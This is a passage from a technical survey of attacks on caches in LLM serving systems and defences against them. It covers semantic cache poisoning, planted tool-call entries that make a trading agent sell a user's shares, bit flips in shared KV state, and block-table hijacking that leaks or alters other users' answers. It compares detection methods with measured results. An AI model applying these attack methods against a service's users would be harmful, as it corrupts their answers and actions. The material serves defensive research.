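Averaged over the first two rows, the slower version hit 86% of the time. In 81% to 83% of cases, the victim's reply also carried out the malicious instruction. More than 92% of questions hit when the attacker's public model was the same as the cache's, compared with 50% to 87% when it was different.

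The same attack can change what an agent does. Some agents cache a *tool call*, an instruction to run a program or use an outside service, together with its result. In a test based on a public benchmark of tool use, 90.6% of the attacked requests hit a planted entry. The share of tasks in which the agent picked the right tool fell from 93.2% to 8.7%, and the share of correct answers from 87.0% to 3.2%.

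The researchers also built a trading agent with GPTCache in front of it. A user who asked for investment advice based on recent news normally received a cautious reply, and the agent made no trade. The attacker then planted a question whose stored answer included an order to sell 5,000 shares. When the user asked about the news again, the cache returned the planted answer and the agent sold shares from the user's account. This is a single demonstration, but it shows why stored actions are riskier than stored text, since an agent may carry out an order before anyone can see it and question it.

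### Does similarity matching make collisions unavoidable?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that semantic caches are vulnerable by nature. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A semantic cache treats two questions as the same if their embeddings are close enough. Its key therefore behaves like a *fuzzy hash*, which gives similar inputs the same value.
2. To save work, the cache has to match questions that differ only slightly. This property is called locality.
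3. A collision-resistant hash function needs the opposite property, the avalanche effect, in which a tiny change to the input changes the output completely.
4. A key cannot have both properties, so semantic keys cannot resist collisions.
5. Attackers can search for texts that mean something else but have nearly the same embedding as a target.
6. Semantic caches are therefore inherently open to attack.

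The first four steps hold, but "collision" there means any two different texts with the same key. That includes "How do I get a refund?" and "How can I get my money back?", which the cache is supposed to match. An attacker needs a harmful collision, in which the stored answer is wrong for the new question. Locality requires questions with the same meaning to have close keys. This is compatible with safety, which requires questions with close keys to have the same answer. If a program could perfectly rewrite every question into a standard form, a cache could hash that form with SHA-256. Paraphrases would match, and nobody could construct a harmful collision.

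The conclusion depends mainly on the fifth step, a fact about present embedding models, and the attack results support that step strongly. Wu, Wang and colleagues didn't need a search, because a copied question with a little steering text was close enough. "Inherent" fairly describes the caches people use now, but the argument doesn't prove it for every possible way of matching by meaning.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also give a formula. For one stored answer, let h be the share of requests that match its key, and let Pr[valid] be the share of requests for which that answer would be correct. Then

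Pr[wrong | hit] ≥ 1 − Pr[valid] / h.

Correct hits cannot outnumber the requests for which the answer is correct, so wrong hits make up at least h − Pr[valid] of all requests. Dividing by h gives the formula.

Suppose a help line receives 100 requests and the stored answer would be right for 50 of them, so Pr[valid] = 0.5. If 60 requests hit (h = 0.6), at least ten of them must get a wrong answer, which is one hit in six. If only 30 hit (h = 0.3), the formula gives −0.67. A probability can't be negative, so this result doesn't limit the error rate, and anywhere from none to all of the 30 hits could be wrong.

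This statement is about averages, and it holds for any matching rule, including an exact one. It doesn't measure how easily an attacker can create a harmful match. If Carla plants an answer that is wrong for everyone, Pr[valid] is 0 and we can correctly conclude from the formula that every hit is wrong, but not whether anyone will hit her entry. A cache may also be easy to poison even when the formula doesn't indicate a problem.

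### Wrong hits without an attacker

Ordinary traffic also produces many wrong hits. Zhang, Yao and colleagues replayed three public sets of prompts at a similarity threshold of 0.90. They counted a hit as valid only if the dataset put both prompts in the same group. By that strict standard, 84% of the hits on chatbot prompts were wrong, as were 86% on search queries and 47% on classification tasks.

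AWS's test, on a chatbot set with the same number of prompts, found far fewer errors at a threshold of only 0.50. The two tests probably judged answers differently and used different embedding models. With the model in the replay, good paraphrases could score above 0.99, so 0.90 was a loose setting.

The prompts come from the test sets for vCache, a system Schroeder and colleagues designed to limit wrong hits. According to *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026), their work showed that the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily, so no single threshold separates them well.

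vCache learns a separate rule for each entry. As *MVR-cache* (2026) describes, the cache keeps a record for every stored question. Whenever a later question has that entry as its nearest neighbour and the language model answers afresh, vCache notes the similarity and whether the fresh answer matched the stored one. From this record it estimates the probability that the stored answer is correct at similarity s:

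Pr[correct | s] = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − θ))).

Here θ is the similarity at which the stored answer has a 50% chance of being right, and γ is how steeply that chance rises around θ. For an entry with θ = 0.90 and γ = 50, the estimate rises from 50% at a similarity of 0.90 to 98% at 0.98. For an entry with θ = 0.70 and the same γ, it reaches 98% at 0.78. The first entry might be a question whose answer changes when one word changes, and the second a question that people phrase in many ways.

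The operator sets a maximum error rate, such as 2%. vCache estimates the chance that a stored answer is wrong, erring on the high side because it may have few past results to go on, and then uses a random draw to decide whether to serve that answer or call the model. If the stored answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, serving it one time in five and calling the model otherwise lowers the overall chance of a wrong answer to 0.2 × 10%, or 2%.

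The guarantee depends on the curve having the right shape and on questions arriving independently from a stable distribution, according to *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026). The budget also limits wrong hits as a share of all questions, so if a tenth of questions hit the cache and the budget is 2%, a fifth of the hits could be wrong.

Another limit is that "correct" means only that the stored answer agrees with the model's. *Many Steps into One* (2026) reports tests of a rebuilt vCache on tasks for AI agents. With budgets of 1% to 5%, vCache answered 6% to 26% of questions from the cache. Measured against the true answers, 62% to 92% of those hits were wrong, because the model was right only 8% to 38% of the time.

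vCache might also resist some poisoning. A planted answer has no record at first, so early matches would often go to the model, and its fresh answers would count against the planted one. But Carla could send further questions that draw the same planted answer and so build up a good record for it. Her questions would break the assumption that traffic is independent, so the guarantee doesn't cover this case.

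### What an embedding leaves out

For a hit to be valid, the stored answer also has to meet any conditions or instructions in the new question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues argue that the two embeddings may not contain enough information to decide whether it does. Let Y be whether a hit is valid, X the three texts (the stored question, the new question and the stored answer) and Z the embeddings of the two questions. Write I(Y; X) for the amount of information that X gives about Y, and I(Y; X | Z) for what the texts add once the embeddings are known. Then

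I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X) − I(Y; X | Z).

The embeddings are computed from the texts, so they can't contain more information about validity than the texts do, and they contain less if they lose any of it. If two stored questions have the same embedding but only one has the right answer, any rule that uses only embeddings has to accept both or reject both, even if it replaces cosine similarity with a better formula.

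To measure how much information the embeddings lose, the researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise invalid hits and tested them on a type of attack that was not in the training data. Each classifier could reject at most about 5% of honest hits. One that used only the two questions' embeddings blocked 61.5% of the poisoned hits, and adding the stored answer's embedding raised this to 76.3%. A classifier that used three scores from the researchers' own text-based test blocked 96.7%. A better classifier might get more out of the embeddings, but the three sets of inputs ranked in the same order when the researchers used a small neural network.

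### Deleting parts of the stored question

Their test relies on planted questions having two parts. If the cache removes the steering text, the rest should resemble the victim's question more than the full text did. Removing part of a legitimate paraphrase usually makes it less similar. The *deletion gain* is the highest similarity that any shortened version reaches, minus the similarity of the full stored question.

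Some harmless phrases also produce a gain, so a second check asks whether the deleted text influenced the stored answer. It looks for deleted words that reappear in the answer but not in the new question, and it measures whether the deletion makes the stored question less similar to its answer. The cache rejects a hit only if both checks point to a problem. Three examples from the study, all on the same embedding model, show how they combine:

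| Stored question | Best deletion | Similarity to the new question, before and after | Deleted text linked to the answer? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Samuel Blackwell died, with a planted year at the end | The year | 0.974 → 0.996 | Yes, the answer repeats the year | Reject |
| The name of John Adams's wife | The opening words | 0.996 → 0.995 | Not relevant, since similarity fell | Serve |
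| "Please tell me", then a question about the longest English word | "Please tell me" | 0.939 → 0.986 | No | Serve |

Because the start of the steering text is unknown, the cache cuts each stored question into four equal parts and also into two-word pieces, then tries every run of neighbouring pieces. It doesn't need to find the exact boundary. If removing exactly the steering text would raise the similarity by γ (a different quantity from vCache's γ), and some shortened version has an embedding within distance ε of the clean question's, the gain is at least γ − ε. The cache embeds all the shortened versions when it stores the entry, so a hit needs only a few multiplications.

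The researchers tested about 2,400 planted entries at a setting that rejects roughly 5% of honest hits:

| Attack | Entries blocked | Attack success without the test | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, natural-sounding questions that hint at a wrong answer | 82.0% | 30.0% | 0.6% |
| Wu, Wang and colleagues' method | 95.6% | 80.2% | 2.6% |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues' method | 98.2% | 91.6% | 1.4% |

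The first attack, which the researchers devised themselves, is the hardest to detect. When it blended the hint completely into the question, the test blocked only 69.9% of entries. But such questions worked on the model less often, succeeding only 17.3% of the time even without a defence.

The same trade-off appeared when attackers adapted. In one test the attacker knew the rule and its thresholds and saw the score of each attempt. The defence cut this attacker's success from 26.2% to 2.5%. The cache accepted 1,360 of the attacker's questions, but only 17 of them carried the planted answer. In another test the attacker also knew the victim's exact wording, and the defence cut success from 58.7% to 8.7%. Both attackers had limited opportunities, however. The one with feedback had only two rounds, and the share of its accepted questions that succeeded rose from 0.70% in the first to 1.65% in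 the second, so an attacker with more rounds might do better.

The test also assumes that the model answers any plain rewording of the question correctly. Otherwise, an attacker could store one of the model's existing errors without any steering text. The test further assumes that the stored question includes everything the attacker wrote. If a chatbot stores only the last message of a conversation, Carla can put her invented news in an earlier message, where the test can't find it. That earlier message is then an unkeyed input, like the header in the web attacks.

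On the three replayed sets of real prompts, the test rejected 5.0% to 5.9% of valid hits. Counting valid and wrong hits together, it rejected 30.6% of hits on chatbot prompts, and most of those rejected were wrong. It rejected 7.4% of hits on classification tasks and only 3.5% on search queries. Since 86% of the search-query hits were wrong, it caught about one wrong hit in thirty there. A test that looks for steering text can't replace a well-chosen threshold, because most ordinary wrong hits contain none. The test also does worse on honest questions with an added instruction, such as a request for a short answer, rejecting 5.7% to 12.9% of their hits.

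### Checking the answer before serving it

Another approach is to compare the stored answer with the new question, or to ask a second model whether the entry fits. Wu, Ying and colleagues had a model with 7 billion parameters review each hit. This cut the average success rate of their attack from 66% to 27% and delayed the first word by 0.2 to 3 seconds. GPTCache has accepted their code for this check as an option. The extra call takes little compute with a small model, but *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* objects that calling a model on many requests removes much of the speed gained by caching.

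Wu, Wang and colleagues measured the perplexity of the stored answer as a reply to the new question, meaning how surprising it is. For example, a description of Mount Fuji is a surprising reply to a question about the world's highest mountain. Their detection method had an F1 score of 0.87, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. Existing filters that inspect only the question averaged between 0.37 and 0.53. The researchers warn that their method is weaker on questions of opinion, since praise for an obscure headset is a natural reply to a question about the best headset.

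When a question matches a stored one, *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a small model write the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer and serves the stored answer only if its first 20 tokens are similar. Otherwise, the main model can keep the draft tokens it accepts and continue from there. The attacker has full control over the planted question but much less over how the model words its reply.

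Liang and colleagues prove that this catches an attack with probability at least 1 − p, where p is the small chance that two clearly different texts match anyway. The proof assumes that the planted answer differs substantially in meaning from the right one and that its opening reflects that difference. How much the opening must reflect depends on the answer's length. Suppose the shorter of the two answers has 300 tokens, and the full answers are at least twice as far apart as the check requires. For the first 20 tokens to suffice, each token cut from the end may reduce the distance between the answers by no more than about a quarter of one percent. This is demanding, so the experiments matter more than the theorem for long answers.

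In those experiments, LaCache brought the attack hit rate close to zero and kept more than 90% of honest hits. Zhang, Yao and colleagues got much worse results when they tested LaCache on short factual answers. A wrong answer such as "The tallest mountain in the Alps is the Matterhorn" differs from the right one by a single name, and the two have similar embeddings. The answers that Liang and colleagues planted included refusals, advertising and malicious content, which are easier to tell from an honest reply.

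### Protection and delay compared

Zhang, Yao and colleagues ran the main defences on the same entries, each with a budget of about 5% of honest hits rejected. The middle columns give the share of planted entries that each defence blocked:

| Defence | Short, natural-sounding questions | Wu, Wang and colleagues' attack | Zhang, Liu and colleagues' attack | Added delay per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
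| Higher threshold | 24.0% | 37.2% | 95.5% | None |
| LaCache | 39.3% | 36.8% | 100% | 109 ms |
| Small model as judge | 41.4% | 23.7% | 100% | 47 ms |
| Larger model as judge, ten votes | 72.3% | 69.5% | 100% | 4,440 ms |
| Deletion test | 82.0% | 95.6% | 98.2% | 0.02 to 0.12 ms |

Almost any defense stops the searched collisions, because their text is so unlike a normal question. The other two attacks are harder to stop, and a higher threshold blocks few of them relative to the honest hits it loses. The larger judge protects much better, but it takes more than four seconds, which defeats the purpose of a cache. Showing the judges the stored answer as well made them worse. The larger one then flagged 30% of honest factual entries in all ten votes, so it couldn't stay within the budget and blocked nothing.

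The share of blocked entries slightly understates how well LaCache works, because some planted questions never produced the wrong answer. LaCache reduced the first attack's success rate from 30.0% to 5.6% and the second's from 80.2% to 44.9%. The comparison comes from the team that invented the deletion test and devised one of the three attacks, and nobody else appears to have repeated it.

On this evidence, the deletion test is the best first choice for a cache that stores complete questions. It adds almost no work when a question matches a stored entry, though each entry takes an extra 11 to 104 kilobytes and the cache has to embed 15 to 135 shortened versions when it stores one. The study's two hardest attacks used factual questions with a clear wrong answer. The test checks for steering text and doesn't depend on the right answer, so it may also work for product recommendations and other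 matters of opinion, but the study didn't measure this. Separate caches for each user would stop strangers from poisoning one another's answers, but they would also remove most of the savings, because one person rarely asks the same question twice.

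## Changing stored model state after it was written

The attacks on model caches described so far either store a bad entry or use the lookup to match a request to the wrong one. A cache with sound keys and correct entries avoids both, but it still relies on the last premise behind exact prefix caching, that nobody alters stored state. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine what happens when that state, or the table that locates it, changes.

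### One copy for every reader

vLLM keeps KV state in one large area of memory, divided into numbered blocks. A *block table* lists, for each request, the numbers of the blocks that hold its state. Suppose the railway chatbot's system prompt fills two blocks and Ana's and Ben's questions fill one each:

| Part of the prompt | Ana's row in the table | Ben's row in the table |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, first half | Block 4 | Block 4 |
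| System prompt, second half | Block 7 | Block 7 |
| The user's own question | Block 9 | Block 12 |

The service holds a single copy of blocks 4 and 7, so if a number in block 7 changes, the model reads the wrong number for everyone who uses the chatbot, including Ana and Ben, until the block leaves the cache. A change to the table can instead make the model read the wrong block. If the last entry in Ben's row changes from 12 to 9, the model answers Ben from the state of Ana's question.

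vLLM's own code is not supposed to rewrite a full block, but the memory stays writable, and ordinary bugs break the rule. Cheong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KVGuard*, collected 29 past memory bugs from vLLM and SGLang and found eight new ones. In one of the old bugs, a request wrote the state of its own next word over part of a shared block, and every later request with the same opening read the wrong word. In another, the software freed a block that the prefix cache still listed, and a different request then filled it. Most of the past bugs showed no symptom when the researchers replayed them, though one changed 30 of 64 answers.

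### One flipped bit in a shared block

An attacker who shares a graphics processor with the service might do such damage on purpose, because some hardware faults flip single bits in another program's memory. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, measured how much harm one flipped bit could do. They flipped the bits in software and assumed that an attacker could hit any bit they chose, so their results describe a worst case.

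The model, Qwen3-8B, stored each number in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and seven for the digits. Flipping the last digit bit changes the number by less than 1%, while flipping the top exponent bit can make it extremely large. The researchers ran 150 trials for each bit position, each time flipping that bit in a randomly chosen number within the shared system prompt.

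Flipping a bit changed between 20% and 92% of the answers that used the damaged prompt, depending on the bit's position. At 13 of the 16 positions, the answers stayed fluent and on topic in more than 99% of trials, but many of them changed. For example, one answer suggested labelling an atom "Hydrogen" or "Helium" before the flip and "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen" after it. The other three positions, all in the upper exponent, caused 175 of the 176 collapses into repetition or nonsense.

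Requests with a different system prompt received exactly the same answers as before in all 120 trials that tested this. In 240 runs of 100 requests each, the share of changed answers stayed roughly constant from the first request to the last, and the cache never evicted the damaged block. An operator who watches average quality would see most customers unaffected, and the affected customers' answers would look normal.

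A changed answer may still be correct, so the same researchers counted wrong answers in a follow-up from November 2026, *From Token Changes to Task Failures*. They again simulated the flips, this time at two of the 13 quiet positions, and applied 30 flips at each position to every question. The results for the highest digit bit were:

| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
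|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 13% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia questions | 0.5% | 0.3% | 59% |

The flip rarely changed a trivia answer, despite the 59% figure for trivia. It did the most harm on reasoning questions, where about one in 26 correct answers became wrong. But processing those questions in different batches made 1.5% of the answers wrong even without a flip, and nearly half of the harmed answers broke the required format, which a simple check would detect.

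Almost all the harm was on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong anyway. These questions made up 11% of the trivia set and accounted for all of the harm there. The wrong answers therefore look like the model's ordinary mistakes, and Yamamoto and Matsuura conclude that operators should check the cached blocks rather than the output. In a smaller test, the system prompt forbade medical advice. With 11 of the 30 flips, the model still refused but then added a medical claim of its own, but only on two of the 89 requests.

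The researchers rate the severity at 5.3 out of 10, mostly because a flip in the exponent could make a whole service unusable. Flips in the quiet positions alone would score 2.5. Nobody has carried out the full attack on real hardware. Other researchers have detected cached prefixes and have flipped bits in one common type of graphics memory, but none has placed a flip in a long-lived shared block. No one has shown such flips in the high-bandwidth memory of larger data-centre processors, and error-correcting memory detects most of them. vLLM's maintainers declined a proposed patch in April 2026 because they found the threat implausible in current deployments. That judgement is fair for operators with exclusive use of their graphics processors, but weaker for anyone who rents part of a shared card.

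With enough preparation, an attacker can sometimes choose the model's answer. Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025), in *CacheTrap*, flipped one bit in the state of a request that the model was still processing. On tasks with four to six possible answers, five open models gave the attacker's chosen answer in nearly every case. No other user reads that state, so the effect ends with the request. Al Nahian and colleagues also report doing this with a physical fault on a workstation graphics card. Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026), in *BlockJack*, describe that hardware test more narrowly, as a repeat of an earlier bit-flip benchmark.

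### Sending a request to someone else's block

BlockJack, published in November 2026, is an attack on the block table. It leaves the stored state intact but changes one table entry, which makes the model read another customer's block. If Carla's entry is changed to point to Ben's question, her answer can reveal what Ben wrote. If Ben's entry is changed to point to Carla's question, her text shapes his answer.

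In the researchers' example of the first case, one user asked about flu and another about lung cancer. After the change, the reply to the first user discussed treatment for stage 2 lung cancer. All seven models tested, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters, leaked information this way.

For the second case, the researchers built 248 medical scenarios from real patients' messages. In one, a user described crushing chest pain, a numb arm and cold sweats, and was normally advised to seek help immediately. When the model instead read another user's description of mild chest pain, it suggested food and stress might be the cause. Across the seven tested models, 5.2% to 41.1% of the altered replies recommended less urgent care while still seeming to fit the patient's question. Five other language models judged the replies, and the range reflects differences between the judges as well as between the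 tested models. Replies fitted the question less often when the attacker had asked about an unrelated complaint.

The researchers obtained these results by writing the wrong entry into the table themselves. They also made 20 attempts with real hardware faults, each lasting up to 90 minutes, on a version of vLLM that runs on an ordinary processor. Three of ten attempts to read another user's text succeeded, as did eight of ten attempts to alter an answer. But the researchers used a modified operating system to put the table in a suitable place and paused the service during each attempt, neither of which an ordinary customer could do. They didn't attempt the full attack on a graphics processor. On a busy server, the attacker may also be unable to predict whose block the changed entry will reach.

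vLLM confirmed the vulnerability within a week of the report in September 2026, and the maintainer of Sonar, an engine based on vLLM, reproduced it in November. Both projects wrote patches that compare each table entry with a separate record before use. The patches rejected every corrupted entry in the researchers' tests. A cache salt would not help, because the lookup has already finished when the table changes.

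### Attackers who can write to the cache directly

Two studies from 2025 assume that the attacker can already reach the stored state. *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan, 2025) considers an attacker who can read and write KV state in storage or while it moves between machines. The researchers had Qwen3 models explain how to make espresso, then replaced part of the state with state from an explanation of how stars live and die. In 64 of 324 runs the model changed the subject, sometimes hundreds of tokens later. This happened only when they replaced the state in every layer, and never when they replaced it in a quarter of the layers.

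Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?*, added noise to the stored attention keys. The strongest noise cut a question-answering score from 77.4 to 7.2 out of 100, and accuracy at judging whether a film review is positive from 91% to 69.5%. They report that tasks for AI agents were unaffected, but the success rate before the attack was 33% on one of these tasks and zero on another, so the attack had little room to lower it. Their tests of defences can't show that the defences work, because the attack caused no loss of accuracy in those tests even without a defence.

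Write access is a very strong assumption inside a running server, because an attacker who can rewrite the model's working memory can probably alter the prompt or the answer too, and has little need for the cache. The assumption is more realistic when a service keeps KV state on disks or on other machines, as LMCache allows. An attacker might then control the storage or the network without controlling the computer that runs the model.

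### Is this cache poisoning?

Zhu and colleagues separate attacks that act while a service builds its cache, such as semantic cache poisoning and HijackKV, from direct tampering afterward. The distinction makes sense partly because MITRE describes poisoning as placing harmful material in a cache, and a random bit flip adds nothing that anyone wrote. The attacker also sends no crafted request and can't choose which answers go wrong or what they contain.

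However, the four-condition definition doesn't require the attacker to choose the content. Making a web cache store an error page counts as poisoning even though the attacker doesn't write the error message. A flipped bit in the stored state of a shared system prompt meets all four conditions: the attacker has altered the stored value, legitimate requests match its key, the value is wrong for them, and it stays in the cache. Emptying the cache also repairs the damage, as with other poisoned entries. On balance it is cache poisoning, though a crude kind that suits sabotage better than fraud or advertising.

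BlockJack is harder to classify because the attacker does choose the content. When Carla's question shapes Ben's answer, she has written a request for that purpose and the service has stored its state. But Ben's request never matches the cache key of her entry, and the entry is correct for anyone who does match it. The second condition fails, so the attack tampers with the table but doesn't poison the cache. The version that reveals Ben's question to Carla is closer to web cache deception, since the attacker reads the victim's data. CacheTrap isn't poisoning either, because it damages state that only one request uses. Replacing a stored prefix that other people's requests will match would be poisoning in the full sense. Ganesh and colleagues describe this as possible but didn't test it.

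### Checksums and tags

A *checksum* is a short number computed from a block's contents. In the design that Yamamoto and Matsuura proposed to vLLM, the service computes a SHA-256 checksum of a block's KV state when it stores the block and again at every hit. If the two differ, it discards the block and recomputes the state. The hash in the cache key can't detect damage to the stored state because it covers only the tokens.

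The check caught all 120 simulated flips and raised no false alarms. With it, a flip could do damage for at most one batch of requests, if it came after the check and before the model read the block. The model produced 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, a difference that is only noise. But the test used one request at a time, a short system prompt, and a machine whose CPU and GPU share memory. Most servers would have to copy each block out of the GPU before checking it. A block of Qwen3-8B's state takes about 2.4 megabytes, so a cache hit on 100,000 tokens would mean copying and hashing nearly 15 gigabytes. Checking the values for such a prompt could take seconds, compared with milliseconds for the keys.

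A checksum doesn't stop an attacker who can also rewrite the checksum. To detect that attacker's changes, the service needs an *authentication tag*, computed with a secret key so that nobody without the secret key can produce a valid tag for altered contents. The tag resembles the signature on a DNS record, except that anyone who can check a tag can also create one. The tag should also cover the block's cache key. Otherwise an attacker could replace a block and its tag with another genuine block and its tag.

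| Change | Checksum | Tag covering contents and cache key | Separate record of the block table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped bit in a block | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Attacker rewrites a block and its checksum | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Attacker swaps in another genuine block | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Table entry changes after the lookup | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| State already wrong when the service stored it | Missed | Missed | Missed |

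Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, built a system of this kind called VeilKV. It encrypts each stored block and, before releasing a block to the model, checks its tag and its link to the preceding prefix. They tested it in a running copy of vLLM.

Encryption may be slow. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) measured about 3.0 seconds per gigabyte of KV state for AES, the standard method, compared with 3.4 seconds to compute the state from scratch. At that speed, a cache would save almost no time. The test used a deliberately unoptimised program, so a real system should be faster, but the test also left out the tag, which would add time. The same study proposed a scrambling method that took only 0.015 seconds per gigabyte. Yi and colleagues broke it, recovering every token in the scrambled blocks, though not their order.

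The simplest protection for the block table is the separate record that vLLM and Sonar adopted. Wang and colleagues say it slows the service but give no figure. Cheong and colleagues built a more thorough checker, which tracks the requests that may read or write each block and whether each part of the block contains valid state. It caught all 37 bugs with no false alarms and used at most 0.11% extra memory. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it slowed the generation of each token by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang. With a 1-billion-parameter model and long prompts, it made generation up to eleven times slower. Cheong and colleagues intend it for testing software before release.

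Tags work well for state that arrives from a disk or another machine, because the service can check each block once when it arrives. After that, the model reads the plain numbers from memory for every token it generates, and the service won't detect a change made there until the next check.

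## Which web and DNS defences carry over to model caches

Operators of web, DNS and build caches learned five rules, mostly from attacks, and one of them is to authenticate stored values. Each rule depends on some fact about those caches that doesn't always hold for a cache of model state or finished answers.

### Put every input that matters into the key

On the web, this rule works if a site's owner can list all the inputs that affect a page. Kettle's attacks succeeded because the lists were incomplete, often because a framework read a header that the site's developers had never heard of. In DNS the list is short, since the name and record type almost completely determine the answer.

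An exact prefix cache is closer to DNS. KV state depends on the tokens, any attached images and adapters, and a few settings, and the software that computes the key usually also runs the model. One team can therefore list every input the key needs. Anthropic publishes part of its list as advice on avoiding cache misses. Changing a tool definition invalidates the whole stored prefix, and switching between standard and "fast" speed invalidates the stored system prompt and messages. The list has to be kept up to date because each new feature can add an input, as when vLLM left image dimensions out of its key. Hashing a very long prompt takes only a few milliseconds.

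Position-independent reuse can't follow the rule at all, because a key that included the text before a chunk would match only exact prefixes.

A semantic cache can follow it in part, by comparing some inputs exactly and only the question by similarity. The railway's cache might require the same system prompt, language and model version before it compares two questions. That would close the gap in Microsoft's sample configuration, which ignores system messages. But every exact field divides the store. If the chatbot serves twenty languages, somebody has to ask each question once in each language before the cache can answer it in that language. The exact fields also don't stop Carla's false news about bicycles, because her question and Ben's have the same system prompt, language and model.

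### Do not store results that other inputs have shaped

Some inputs can't go into the cache key. Website owners handle these by marking personal pages as private, so that shared caches don't store them, or by removing the input before the request reaches the origin server. Either way, someone has to know which results the input affects.

An exact prefix cache follows this rule automatically once its key is complete. For position-independent reuse, it is the most important of the five rules, and the service can follow it because it assembled the prompt itself. Computing each chunk alone removes the influence of the earlier text, much as a web cache removes `utm_content` from an address before forwarding it, but the service must process new chunks twice.

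A semantic cache can apply the rule to everything in the prompt except the question. If the application added earlier messages, account details or retrieved documents, it can leave the answer out of the cache. Carla then can't hide her invented news in an earlier message. But most chats and nearly all agent sessions include such context, so the cache would store little more than answers to opening questions.

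If the news is in the question itself, the text is already part of the key, even if it barely changes it. Kettle's advice to rewrite the request still suggests a remedy. A small model could reduce each question to a plain form, and the service could both embed that form and send it to the main model. Carla's extra sentence would either stay in both the key and the prompt, moving her question away from Ben's, or be removed from both. The rewriting would delay every request, and an attacker could try to mislead the small model too.

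### Separate caches by trust group

Browsers offer the clearest precedent for separation. A browser's cache serves one person, but for years all the websites that person visited shared it. If Ana had looked up a train, her browser held a copy of the railway's logo. Any other site could load that logo, time the response and learn that she had visited the railway's site. A site could also plant a recognisable set of files and use them to track her. Safari began to split its cache by site in 2013, followed by Chrome in 2020 and Firefox in 2021. The key now includes the site in the address bar, so Ana's browser won't reuse the logo it stored on the railway's pages when another site requests it. Splitting the cache also confines a corrupted entry to the site that corrupted it.

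Partitioning the browser cache by site had little effect on performance. Google's Chrome team reported about 3.6% more cache misses and 4% more data loaded from the network, and pages began to appear about 0.3% later. The effect was small because different sites have few files in common, and the partitioning was reliable because the browser always knows which site the user is visiting. Model caches may not meet either condition.

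vLLM's cache salt does for KV state what the site name does in a browser. vLLM puts the salt into the hash of a prompt's first block, so it changes every key in the chain.

The salt is an optional field in the request, so the operator must decide who sets it. In vLLM's description, users "explicitly agree on a common salt". But if customers can send any salt, Carla can send Ben's. The safe arrangement is for the server that checks logins to set the salt and discard any the client sends. Addagada computes the salt with a keyed hash of the user's verified identity, using a secret kept on the server, so that nobody outside can work out another user's salt. This adds about 1.3 microseconds to a request.

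### Who shares a prompt cache

Customers of commercial services can't change the hash, so they depend on the provider's rules. OpenAI and Anthropic describe theirs in their prompt caching guides. Google describes its rules for Gemini models on its cloud platform in *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

| Provider | Who can share an entry | How long an entry lasts |
|---|---|---|
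| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | One organization, within one processing region | At least 30 minutes, extended by each read, or at least 12 hours at a higher price; at most 24 hours |
| Anthropic | One workspace on its own platform, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry; one organization on Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock | At least five minutes or one hour, restarted by each use |
| Google | One project | At most 24 hours after the write |

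The same Claude model therefore has a wider sharing group on Amazon Bedrock than on Anthropic's own platform. A company that uses workspaces to separate its departments or customers would lose that separation in the cache if it moved to Bedrock.

Developers can also attach the label `prompt_cache_key` to their OpenAI requests. OpenAI writes that it "separates cache reuse between groups of requests", and recommends a different label for each customer to stop customers from probing one another's prompts. But elsewhere in the same guide, OpenAI describes the label's purpose on newer models as "separate cache accounting". Separate accounting could hide one customer's hits from another while both still read the same stored state. A wrong entry would then reach both, so the label alone may not be an adequate defence against poisoning.

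Outsiders can check some of these rules. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%, and the researchers measured the time until the first token of the answer arrived. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for fresh random prompts, and counted a difference as caching only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

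Researchers found caching at eight providers. At seven of them, including OpenAI's service for computing embeddings, users in different organizations shared cache entries. The chat models of OpenAI and Anthropic shared entries only within an organization. At least five providers changed their practice after the researchers reported the results.

A year later the rules still held, but companies between users and providers had created a way around them. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) ran similar tests in November and December 2025 on OpenAI and two companies that host open models, Groq and Fireworks. None of the three shared cache entries between accounts that contacted it directly. Fahey then sent similar requests through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. OpenRouter normally uses its own credentials, so a provider sees all of its users as one customer.

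Users then shared cache entries at all three providers. At Groq, every probe with a reported cached-token count had hit another user's entry. At OpenAI, 4.8% had, and at Fireworks the evidence came from response times. The sharing stopped when users supplied their own provider credentials to OpenRouter. Fahey tested only one model per provider. The results are also a year old, so OpenRouter or the providers may have changed something since. Any application that serves the public through one provider account creates the same problem.

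In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) recommend one salt for each group whose members trust one another, with the group boundary passed down by whichever layer can identify it. That layer may be a gateway, which can identify its users when the provider can't. Unlike a browser, the system that holds a model cache can't always tell whom it is serving.

### What separation costs

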